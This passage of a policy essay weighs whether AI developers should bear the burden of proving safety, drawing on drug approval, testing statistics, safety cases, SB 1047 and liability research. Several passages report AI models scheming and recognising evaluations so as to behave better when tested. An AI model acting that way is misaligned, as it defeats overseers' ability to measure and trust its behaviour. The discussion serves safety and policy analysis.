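Researchers who work on AI safety cases have partial answers to the main criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. They also acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues, who chose to focus on release, said others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Lee and colleagues, who were not replying to Feakins and colleagues, give a reason why AI safety cases must differ somewhat from classical ones. Classical safety cases assume that engineers build to a specification and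 can predict how the parts behave, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model without notice.

An aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker blade is safer because a theory connects the blade's thickness to its strength. An AI developer can record every decision about its training data and still have no comparable theory of how those decisions affect the model's behaviour, though it can sometimes measure the effect. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is the kind of evidence about development that they recommend, and it requires no mechanistic explanation, but it is only as reliable as the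 test used to measure the rate.

Feakins and colleagues report a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if the people writing the case would change their minds when the evidence went against them.

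### Proposals that developers must show safety

Much testing of AI models follows an unstated rule that a model is safe unless testers find a danger. Since at least 2023, critics have argued that the developer should instead have to show that the model is safe, even if testers find nothing. Outside testers have less money than developers, less access to the models and less experience with them, and some dangers may not show up in any existing test.

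Wasil and colleagues give examples of thresholds a regulator might set under their scheme: 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from biological weapons made with AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock society has not prepared for. To show that it meets them, the developer could use evidence about the system's behaviour, internals and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

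The scheme demands more explanation than a safety case alone would, because the regulator could require evidence that the developer understands how its system operates. Wasil and colleagues support this by citing the physicist Richard Feynman's comments on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Earlier space shuttles had returned safely with damage their designers had not expected. Feynman argued that the damage was a warning, and that safe landings did not guarantee the safety of the next flight unless engineers completely understood what was happening.

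Feynman's point is strongest when something has already gone wrong for unknown reasons. If the medication agent ordered one tenfold overdose during testing and nobody could find the cause, the review board would have good reason to demand more evidence of safety before admitting it. The point is weaker when a system has behaved as its developer predicted, even if nobody can follow its internal computations, because there is no unexpected event to explain.

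It is unclear whether the suggested risk thresholds apply to each model, each year or the whole future, and no developer can yet measure a 1 in 100,000 risk of something that has never happened. If the regulator required such a measurement, every developer would fail, however careful. The scheme can work only if the regulator accepts a reasoned argument that the risk is that low, and most of the dispute will then be about that argument.

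### What laws and companies require now

Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that governments' rules for general-purpose AI concentrated on transparency and risk assessment. American state laws still do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

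None of the three makes a developer prove that its model is safe. Publishing a framework still constrains a company somewhat, because California can penalise the company for breaking it. But the threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. An audit can reveal whether a company kept its promises, but keeping them doesn't show that they were good enough.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a safety case. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to judge whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable, not to proceed if they aren't, and to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying their decision. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign. A company does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree, so it can start selling a model while officials still have doubts.

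| Rule or proposal | What the developer must do | Who must be persuaded first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and report incidents | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework and report incidents | Nobody |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Judge the risks acceptable and justify this in a report | The developer itself |
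| OpenAI's training guidelines | Write a safety case and answer a dissent | OpenAI's senior leaders |
| Wasil and colleagues' proposal | Show that each risk is below a threshold | A regulator |

Companies had begun to write safety frameworks before any law required it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published one, and sixteen had agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI (2026) has a main safety framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, and a separate governance framework written to meet California and EU requirements. OpenAI applies the governance framework mainly to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around OpenAI's oversight.

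OpenAI's most demanding rules concern training, which the state laws largely don't cover. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin only at release.

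卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and their auditors get enough access to check them. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs.

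Within the company, these rules put the burden of persuasion on the training team, which has to convince every reviewer, not just a majority. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and judged independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things. They also share an interest in the run going ahead, and nobody outside the company can make them use their vetoes.

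Outsiders are gaining some access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will independently evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its stages from research to internal use to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The assessors can make it harder for OpenAI to deceive itself about safety, but OpenAI still decides whether a model moves forward.

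OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its competitors. In September it urged Congress to require independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A later proposal, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models reach an agreed level of ability. The company argues that a laboratory that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the first threshold should lie or what a developer would have to show to pass. The proposal therefore places a burden on developers without yet setting a standard of proof.

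## Whether safety can be shown without an explanation

The second premise for shifting the burden was that nobody can assume a system is safe if nobody can explain it. This is literally true, but a careful regulator doesn't assume well-understood systems are safe either. The premise matters only if developers of unexplained systems have no other good way to show safety. Medicine is the best test of this, because doctors have always used treatments that work for unknown reasons.

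### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs on the results of clinical trials, whether or not anyone knows how the drugs work. *Refusal to approve an NDA*, in the government's online text of federal regulations (eCFR), lists twenty reasons the agency may refuse a new drug application, and an unknown mechanism is not one of them. The reasons include tests that show the drug is unsafe, tests that "do not show" it is safe, and too little information to decide. Labelling rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require the label to state when the mechanism is unknown, and eCFR has a similar rule for older drugs.

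The maker of every new drug bears the burden of persuasion, even when scientists fully understand the drug's chemistry. A legislature could put the same burden on AI developers before release, whether or not anyone can explain their systems. The lack of an explanation would then affect only how hard the burden was to meet.

The FDA may also refuse a drug if its maker has not tested its safety "by all methods reasonably applicable", a ground that would be more awkward for an AI developer. Under a similar rule, the developer of the medication agent would not need a mechanistic explanation, but it might need to have tried to find one, because examining a model's internals is now a reasonable way to search for hidden faults.

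Knowing the mechanism can also make up for a shortage of patients. FDA's draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) concerns treatments designed for individuals with particular genetic conditions, some of which affect too few people for a randomised trial. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that the maker must identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and aim the treatment at it. The law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* says that the legal standard stays the same, but that a single well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence might meet it.

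### London's case for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that people should judge medical AI the way they judge drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades although nobody is sure why. London also gives examples of explanations that did harm, such as the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of this theory, until trials showed it was false.

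London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, tested accuracy is a better reason for trust than a plausible account of how something works. A less accurate model leaves some patients undiagnosed or wrongly treated, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would restrict each black-box system to tasks on which studies had confirmed its accuracy, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

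*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with London, and point out that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. But they accept the case against black boxes that act on their own, mainly because of legal rights and fair procedure. Their defence of unexplained AI therefore covers a program that advises a doctor, but not an agent that directly controls a pump.

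One reply to London is that drug trial results carry over to new hospitals better than AI test results do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the philosopher Thomas Grote on a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this was a weakness in the algorithm and its training data, which a developer could reveal by being open about how it built the model. That is a fair answer about lighting, which somebody could have anticipated, but it doesn't help with differences that nobody thinks to record.

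In *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), Chan argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, and considers the lithium example the best objection to this view. Chan responds that doctors who prescribe lithium know which facts about the patient they are weighing, so they can hold back if, say, the trials included few people of the patient's age. A doctor can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way, but cannot tell which differences affect the model's output.

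Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They argue that medicine already requires more understanding of some tools than of others, and that only specialists may operate radiography machines because hospitals want to control certain failures. They also argue that no one has to choose between explanations and trials. A developer could use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before spending money on a trial, or to decide which patient characteristics the trial should balance.

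Much of the disagreement is about a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London thinks the prediction was correct and the mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care. He is right, but somebody has to notice the problem before a hospital makes that mistake, and that is much easier with a model people can read. A trial might also have exposed the problem, but only after patients with asthma were harmed.

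Some replies have little to do with whether the system itself is safe. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen observe that an accurate model does not help patients if clinicians respond badly to its advice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. Rueda and colleagues, in *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), accept much of London's argument but hold that fairness requires explanations when AI helps allocate scarce care. A patient refused an intensive care bed may deserve reasons even if the AI ranked patients accurately.

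London's main point still holds despite the replies, because trials can show that a treatment is safe enough without showing why. But the replies make the size and design of the trials much more important.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Let *p* be the chance that the medication agent orders a tenfold overdose on any one order, and suppose that the orders are independent. The probability that *n* orders in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

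(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It means that if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean orders needed | Time at 1,000 orders a day on a ward | Time at a million orders a day in simulation |
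|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 8 years |

Nothing in this calculation depends on how the agent works. The same figures would apply to a drug or a roulette wheel.

A good system can, however, fail a test that allows no errors. Suppose hospital staff order four tenfold overdoses per million orders and the agent orders two. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is below the staff's would take 750,000 orders without an overdose, and the agent has only a 22% chance of achieving that. The developer would do better to run three million orders and report the errors. If there were six, the 95% upper bound would be just under four per million, and the board could accept the agent as safer than the staff.

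The orders also have to be independent. If the developer made its three million test orders by slightly varying 300 prescriptions, the agent might get all of them right for the same 300 reasons. The board would then learn little more than it would from 300 orders, and the upper bound could be as high as 1%.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the limits of this method for software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. The usual target for such systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion hours of faultless operation to support that figure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

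Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose the medication agent orders a tenfold overdose once in 100,000 orders and the pump fails to block one overdose in a hundred. Multiplying the two rates gives one unblocked overdose in ten million orders, and each rate is easy to test separately. But the multiplication assumes that the pump is no more likely to fail on the agent's errors than on other overdoses. If both go wrong with children's doses, the true rate could be close to one in 100,000. Testing whether the failures are independent takes about as many trials as testing the combined system.

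In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before any tests a board considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half for large *n*. After a million correct orders, the agent would have roughly an even chance of completing another million without an error. The board could be more confident only if it had started with better reasons to expect very few failures, based on something other than the tests, such as knowledge of the design.

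For catastrophes, it is hard even to say what counts as one trial. Wasil and colleagues' threshold of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons would require 300,000 trials without a failure. A laboratory can test whether a model refuses a dangerous request or lacks a dangerous skill, but it can't repeat a real-world release 300,000 times to measure how often disaster follows.

### When test results carry over to use

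Test results show how the agent will behave in use only if the inputs are similar to those in the test, the system stays the same, nobody is trying to make it fail, and it does not behave differently because it is being tested. Each of these conditions has been a problem with AI agents.

Inputs and surroundings can change by accident, as when a configuration error let Anthropic's models reach the internet during security tests. Results from a properly isolated test would have shown little about how the models behaved with internet access. Agents are especially prone to such changes because each action affects the inputs they receive next. A medication agent that places one unusual order may soon be reading lab results unlike any in its trials.

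The next condition is that the hospital runs the same system the developer tested. Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated scenarios, so even a minor version update can greatly change a model's behavior. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, notes that some medical AI keeps changing with the data it collects in use. She wants the FDA to rely less on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would reveal changes that the original tests could not, but only after patients had been exposed to them.

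Attackers invalidate the calculation because they do not choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion makes an agent misbehave, three million random tests will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers succeed against safeguards, and that success is a better guide to this danger than any random sample. A medication agent on a closed hospital network faces fewer attackers than one that reads messages from the public.

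The last difficulty is that some AI models can recognise a test and behave better in it, which a drug cannot do. Suppose the agent recognises 99% of its three million test orders as tests and is always careful with those. Only the other 30,000 are evidence of how it would behave on the ward, so the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes the patient is real. The developer can make the tests more realistic, but it can't tell from good results whether the agent still recognises them.

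### Does regulation need a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that tests cannot show deep learning systems to be safe in the way they can for cars and drugs. Regulators test a few cases and draw conclusions about the rest, which requires a theory of cause and effect. In the paper's simplified example, force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. Pharmacology similarly suggests that a patient's weight affects how a drug acts, so a trial should include patients of different weights. Nobody has a comparable theory for a neural network, which may have learned any pattern that was useful in training.

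Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests, three dangerous and three harmless, and the toy handles all of them correctly. But the three dangerous requests contain the word "help" and the harmless ones don't, so the toy may be refusing any request that contains that word. If so, it would give bomb-making instructions to a child whose request didn't include "help". They conclude that nobody can know whether a test of any size indicates how such a system will behave.

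Random sampling can show how often an AI system fails without a theory of how it works. If a regulator tested an AI toy on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those children actually make, the regulator would soon discover that the toy refuses to help with homework. If the toy handled all 3,000 correctly, its error rate on such requests would probably be below one in a thousand, even if it reached its answers for bad reasons. Drug regulators use similar reasoning for medicines whose mechanisms are unknown, assuming that future patients will resemble those in the trials.

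The argument is much stronger for cases outside the sampled population. Engineers can use physics to draw conclusions about an untested crash at 30 km/h, but 3,000 requests from this year's children are a poor guide to what next year's children will ask. Doctors also have some idea from biology of which differences between patients matter, while developers know much less about which differences affect a neural network's output. Stanovsky and colleagues cite image models that tended to label every sports picture as tennis. Similarly, two prescriptions may look alike to a pharmacist but lead the medication agent to very different doses.

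They also warn that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test will eventually pass by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer that tries 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A review board can reduce this risk by using a new test for the final version and asking how many earlier versions failed.

A mathematical proof covering every possible input would avoid the need for sampling. But Stanovsky and colleagues point out that there is no known efficient way to verify even that a large language model starts every sentence with a capital letter.

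They would therefore require a person to approve every AI decision in high-risk uses such as medical devices, however well the system did in tests. For uses with acceptable risks, such as games and spam filters, they would rely on warning labels. They admit that the person might become a "rubber stamp", and that is a serious worry here. If the agent makes one bad order in 200,000 and a nurse approves 200 orders a shift, she will see a bad order about once every thousand shifts. The hospital could plant errors to measure her attention, but it would then be relying on tests again, and she might learn to recognise the planted errors.

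### What a partial explanation adds

A developer can reduce the testing needed to show safety by explaining only part of its model. Suppose engineers show that the agent can order a tenfold overdose only when a prescription gives the dose in micrograms, and that one prescription in a thousand does. To show that the overall rate is below one in a million, the developer then only needs to show that the agent fails on fewer than one in a thousand of those prescriptions. That takes 3,000 trials without an overdose, instead of three million.

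The saving is justified only if the agent has no other way of failing. Showing this is much harder than finding one fault, and in late 2026 nobody could rule out other hidden faults in a large model. If the engineers are wrong, the developer will have concentrated the 3,000 trials on the wrong prescriptions. The developer should therefore also test a broad sample of other orders. The history of radical mastectomy is a good reason not to let a convincing theory replace that sample.

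Partial explanations are more dependable when they address a specific doubt about the tests, as when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Similarly, an engineer might show that the agent and the pump get a patient's weight from different records, which would rule out one reason they might fail together.

### When opacity weakens a case for safety

Suppose the developer offers the medication agent for adult wards only. The version is fixed, no outsider can send it messages, and the pump limits every dose. The agent has handled three million simulated orders drawn from the hospital's own records, and its results over several months of supervised use match the simulation. If the board is satisfied that the agent does not behave differently when it is being tested, the lack of a mechanistic explanation should not affect its decision. The board has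 better evidence about the agent than about many drugs, and probably better evidence than it has about its staff.

Now suppose the developer lets the agent search the internet, read messages from patients and change its own tools. The old trials no longer cover most of what the agent can do, and strangers can look for inputs that make it fail. Opacity weakens the developer's case here because the board must judge untested situations, and nobody can tell which ones resemble the situations already tested. The developer could restrict the agent again, test the new uses, or learn enough about the model to justify relying on the old results.

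The risk also depends on how many hospitals use the agent. Staff in different hospitals mostly make their mistakes separately, but a thousand hospitals running the same agent share its faults. Even if the agent makes fewer errors on average than the staff, it might misread a newly introduced drug in every hospital on the same day. A trial in one hospital could measure the average error rate quite accurately and reveal nothing about that danger. The board could reasonably approve the agent for its own wards while a national regulator, given the same results, asked for a gradual release or more knowledge of how the agent might fail.

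## Whether the rule would deter useful deployment

If the medication agent makes fewer serious errors than the hospital's staff, patients suffer avoidable harm every month that the review board spends asking for more evidence. Opponents of shifting the burden expect similar delays to cause harm wherever people could use AI. Nobody can yet give a full mechanistic explanation of a frontier model, so a law that required one before release would ban every such model.

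In the 2023 online exchange over whether AI companies should prove their models safe, the commenter who saw the demand as a ban guessed that officials might not enforce it literally. They might instead accept a six-thousand-page "proof" that only companies with compliance departments could produce, which would drive out small firms. Or they might ask for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. Neither would necessarily have much to do with safety. Another participant worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one go first.

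The benefits lost this way are hard to see. While a patient injured by the agent can sue, one injured by a tired nurse will never know that a rejected agent would have caught the mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a blog post about drug regulation, describes an "invisible graveyard" of people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner, and argues that it biases regulators towards delay. The paper it discusses, Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2022), adds that people waiting for a drug often turn to untested substitutes. A nurse without an approved dosing agent might likewise ask a general chatbot.

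Current opponents make broader claims. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which led to inventions across the economy. On this view, delaying AI would also delay the discoveries that depend on it. The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to estimate how each AI rule would affect competition and the entry of new firms. It also argues for holding back on regulation while information about the risks accumulates. But waiting to release a system can also produce information, and a legislature that tightens a weak rule later cannot undo deaths that have already occurred.

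Some supporters accept that the rule would slow development. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer with closed practices should have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard. On this view, slower development is justified to stop society from accepting deaths as ordinary AI accidents.

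### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. These provisions did not require developers to give a mechanistic explanation of their models.

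Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in high-risk settings. Including smaller models would have answered the first objection, but it would have placed the burden on the firms least able to bear it.

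Newsom did not reject making developers responsible for safety. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told the California broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause the kinds of harm the bill addressed. He wanted to stop large models from making it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

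The sharpest technical criticism concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Howard (2024) pointed out in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that these models can be retrained with little computation. His example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model that repeated the government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Another group retrained it to contradict those positions, using about 0.03% of the original training time. Under a rule Wiener had announced, the original developer would have escaped liability only if the retraining used more than 25% as much computation as the original training. Qwen's developer would therefore have been responsible for the retrained version, even though it behaved quite differently from the original.

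Howard concluded that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that fixing this would block all large open-weight ones. He later learned that the gap came from an error in a definition, which the drafters had meant to apply to complete systems rather than models. His point about retraining does not depend on that error, because no developer can prove the safety of every retrained version that other people might make.

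### Weighing the two errors

How sure a board should be before it blocks a system depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *A* the cost of wrongly allowing a dangerous system, and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. Allowing the system has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The board should therefore block the system when

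*pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

If allowing a dangerous system does as much harm as blocking a safe one, the board should block a system that is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%, so the developer would have to persuade the board that the system is at least 99% likely to be safe.

A single threshold for all systems works badly when the costs vary. Suppose a regulator considers 100 systems, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous, so about five are dangerous and 95 are safe. Wrongly blocking a safe system costs $1 million.

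| Cost of wrongly allowing one system | Threshold for blocking | Expected cost of allowing all 100 | Expected cost of blocking all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $5 million | $95 million |
| $99 million | 1% | $495 million | $95 million |

If the regulator used the 1% threshold for every system, it would block the systems in the first row and lose $95 million to avoid $5 million in harm. If it used the 50% threshold for every system, it would allow the systems in the second row and accept $495 million in harm to save $95 million.

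Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, traces the formula to a 1968 article by John Kaplan about how sure a jury should be before it convicts. Cullerne Bown complains that its users usually consider only the two kinds of mistake and leave out the value of correct decisions. A board can avoid this by measuring the harm from each mistake as the difference between the results of the wrong decision and those of the right one. For the medication agent, *B* would then include every overdose that a safe agent would have prevented.

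Drug regulation shows how much the best threshold can vary. The FDA's standard threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. This is the trial's error rate, not the probability *p* in the formula, but it involves the same trade-off. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the error rate that would minimise expected harm for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the standard threshold was about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which made the standard somewhat too lenient.

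Regulators may also misjudge the tradeoff because they get more blame for approving a harmful product than for blocking a useful one. In the 2023 exchange, one participant preferred aviation to the FDA as a model for AI, because the FDA had kept safe and effective medicines from patients. Another replied that people rarely criticise aviation regulators for too much caution, since it mostly costs money. A regulator of medical AI would be more like the FDA, because its delays could lead to deaths.

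The formula also treats the supply of systems as fixed, although developers respond to the rules. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, models a court whose mistakes discourage harmless activity as well as harmful activity. Making it easier to hold developers liable deters careless ones, but it also drives away some careful ones. Demanding stronger evidence can therefore increase the number of careful developers wrongly held liable, because more of them enter the market. Suppose 100 careful developers sell medical agents, and courts wrongly hold 10% of them liable. If courts demanded stronger evidence and the error rate fell to 6%, the lower risk might attract another 100 careful developers. Courts would then wrongly hold 12 developers liable instead of 10, although each would face less risk and patients would have twice as many careful developers to choose from.

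The formula also gives a board no way to estimate *p*, so the burden of persuasion still matters when there is too little evidence for any estimate.

### Drug approval after 1962

The best-studied case of a heavier burden of proof before release is Congress's 1962 change to American drug law. Drug makers already needed approval based on safety, but they could sell a drug if the FDA did not reject it within sixty days. The new law ended this automatic approval, so makers could no longer sell a drug because the FDA was still undecided at the deadline. It also required evidence that drugs worked and gave the agency power over clinical trials.

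Far fewer new drugs were introduced in the United States after the 1962 law. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas count 233 drugs based on new chemical compounds from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971. The economist Sam Peltzman had attributed the whole decline to the law. Grabowski and colleagues objected that he had not allowed for other causes. For example, researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, or the thalidomide disaster might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law.

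To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. American regulation seemed to explain part of the decline but could not easily explain all of it. They estimated that regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

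Britain was an imperfect comparison because it introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. Both facts probably made the estimate too low. A more basic limitation is that the study measures the cost of new drugs, not how many patients the law helped or harmed. Peltzman's data suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962, which is evidence against the missing drugs having been useless ones.

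*Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that drugs approved under the FDA's faster priority review were twice as likely to need label changes later. But their median health gain was equivalent to about two months of healthy life, compared with less than three days for other drugs. Benefits of that size may justify accepting more unexpected problems after approval.

The drug evidence shows that a burden of proof can be expensive even when the law does not require an explanation of how a product works, but it is a poor guide to how expensive the burden would be for AI. Drug makers need years of trials on people, while the medication agent's developer can run a million simulated orders in a day. Supervised use on a ward is closer to a drug trial, though, and a delay of several months matters more for software than for a drug, because the developer may replace the software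 within a year.

### Liability and new products

The evidence on lawsuits is more mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that, at the average level of liability, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Companies seem to have spent some of that money on making products safer. But at very high liability costs, the effect on research spending became negative.

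The data came from large firms at a single point in the 1980s, so the cause might run the other way, with inventive firms making riskier products and therefore paying more for insurance. The finding also doesn't show which side of the peak AI developers would be on. A burden that adds a few successful claims could encourage safety research, while one that exposes a small company to claims larger than its assets could bankrupt it.

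Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a clear case of lawsuits harming the market for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, even for products that had caused no trouble, such as heart valves.

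*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. It left out jaw and breast implants so that their failures would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms also lost ground to foreign ones, which could buy materials more easily from foreign suppliers. DuPont and other polymer makers did not cut their patenting, since implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

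Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any gain in safety. They suggest the same could happen in AI and robotics. A company that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses might refuse to supply hospitals if a single overdose claim could cost more than it earns from all its hospital customers. Small companies that build medical agents on that model would then lose their supplier. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont did not design the jaw implant, whereas a model's developer shapes the behaviour that injures the patient.

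Lawsuits against the maker of a product seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type in dispute. The effect did not extend to other device types, patenting did not fall, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer.

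This is reassuring about established companies, but the sample contains no start-ups that a lawsuit might have destroyed, and seven years is a long time in AI. Even successful defences are expensive. The economist Kip Viscusi, co-author of the 1993 study, reports that one contraceptive maker spent $1.5 million in a year on lawsuits it won. He also cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report that partly blamed liability costs for America falling a decade behind Europe in new contraceptives.

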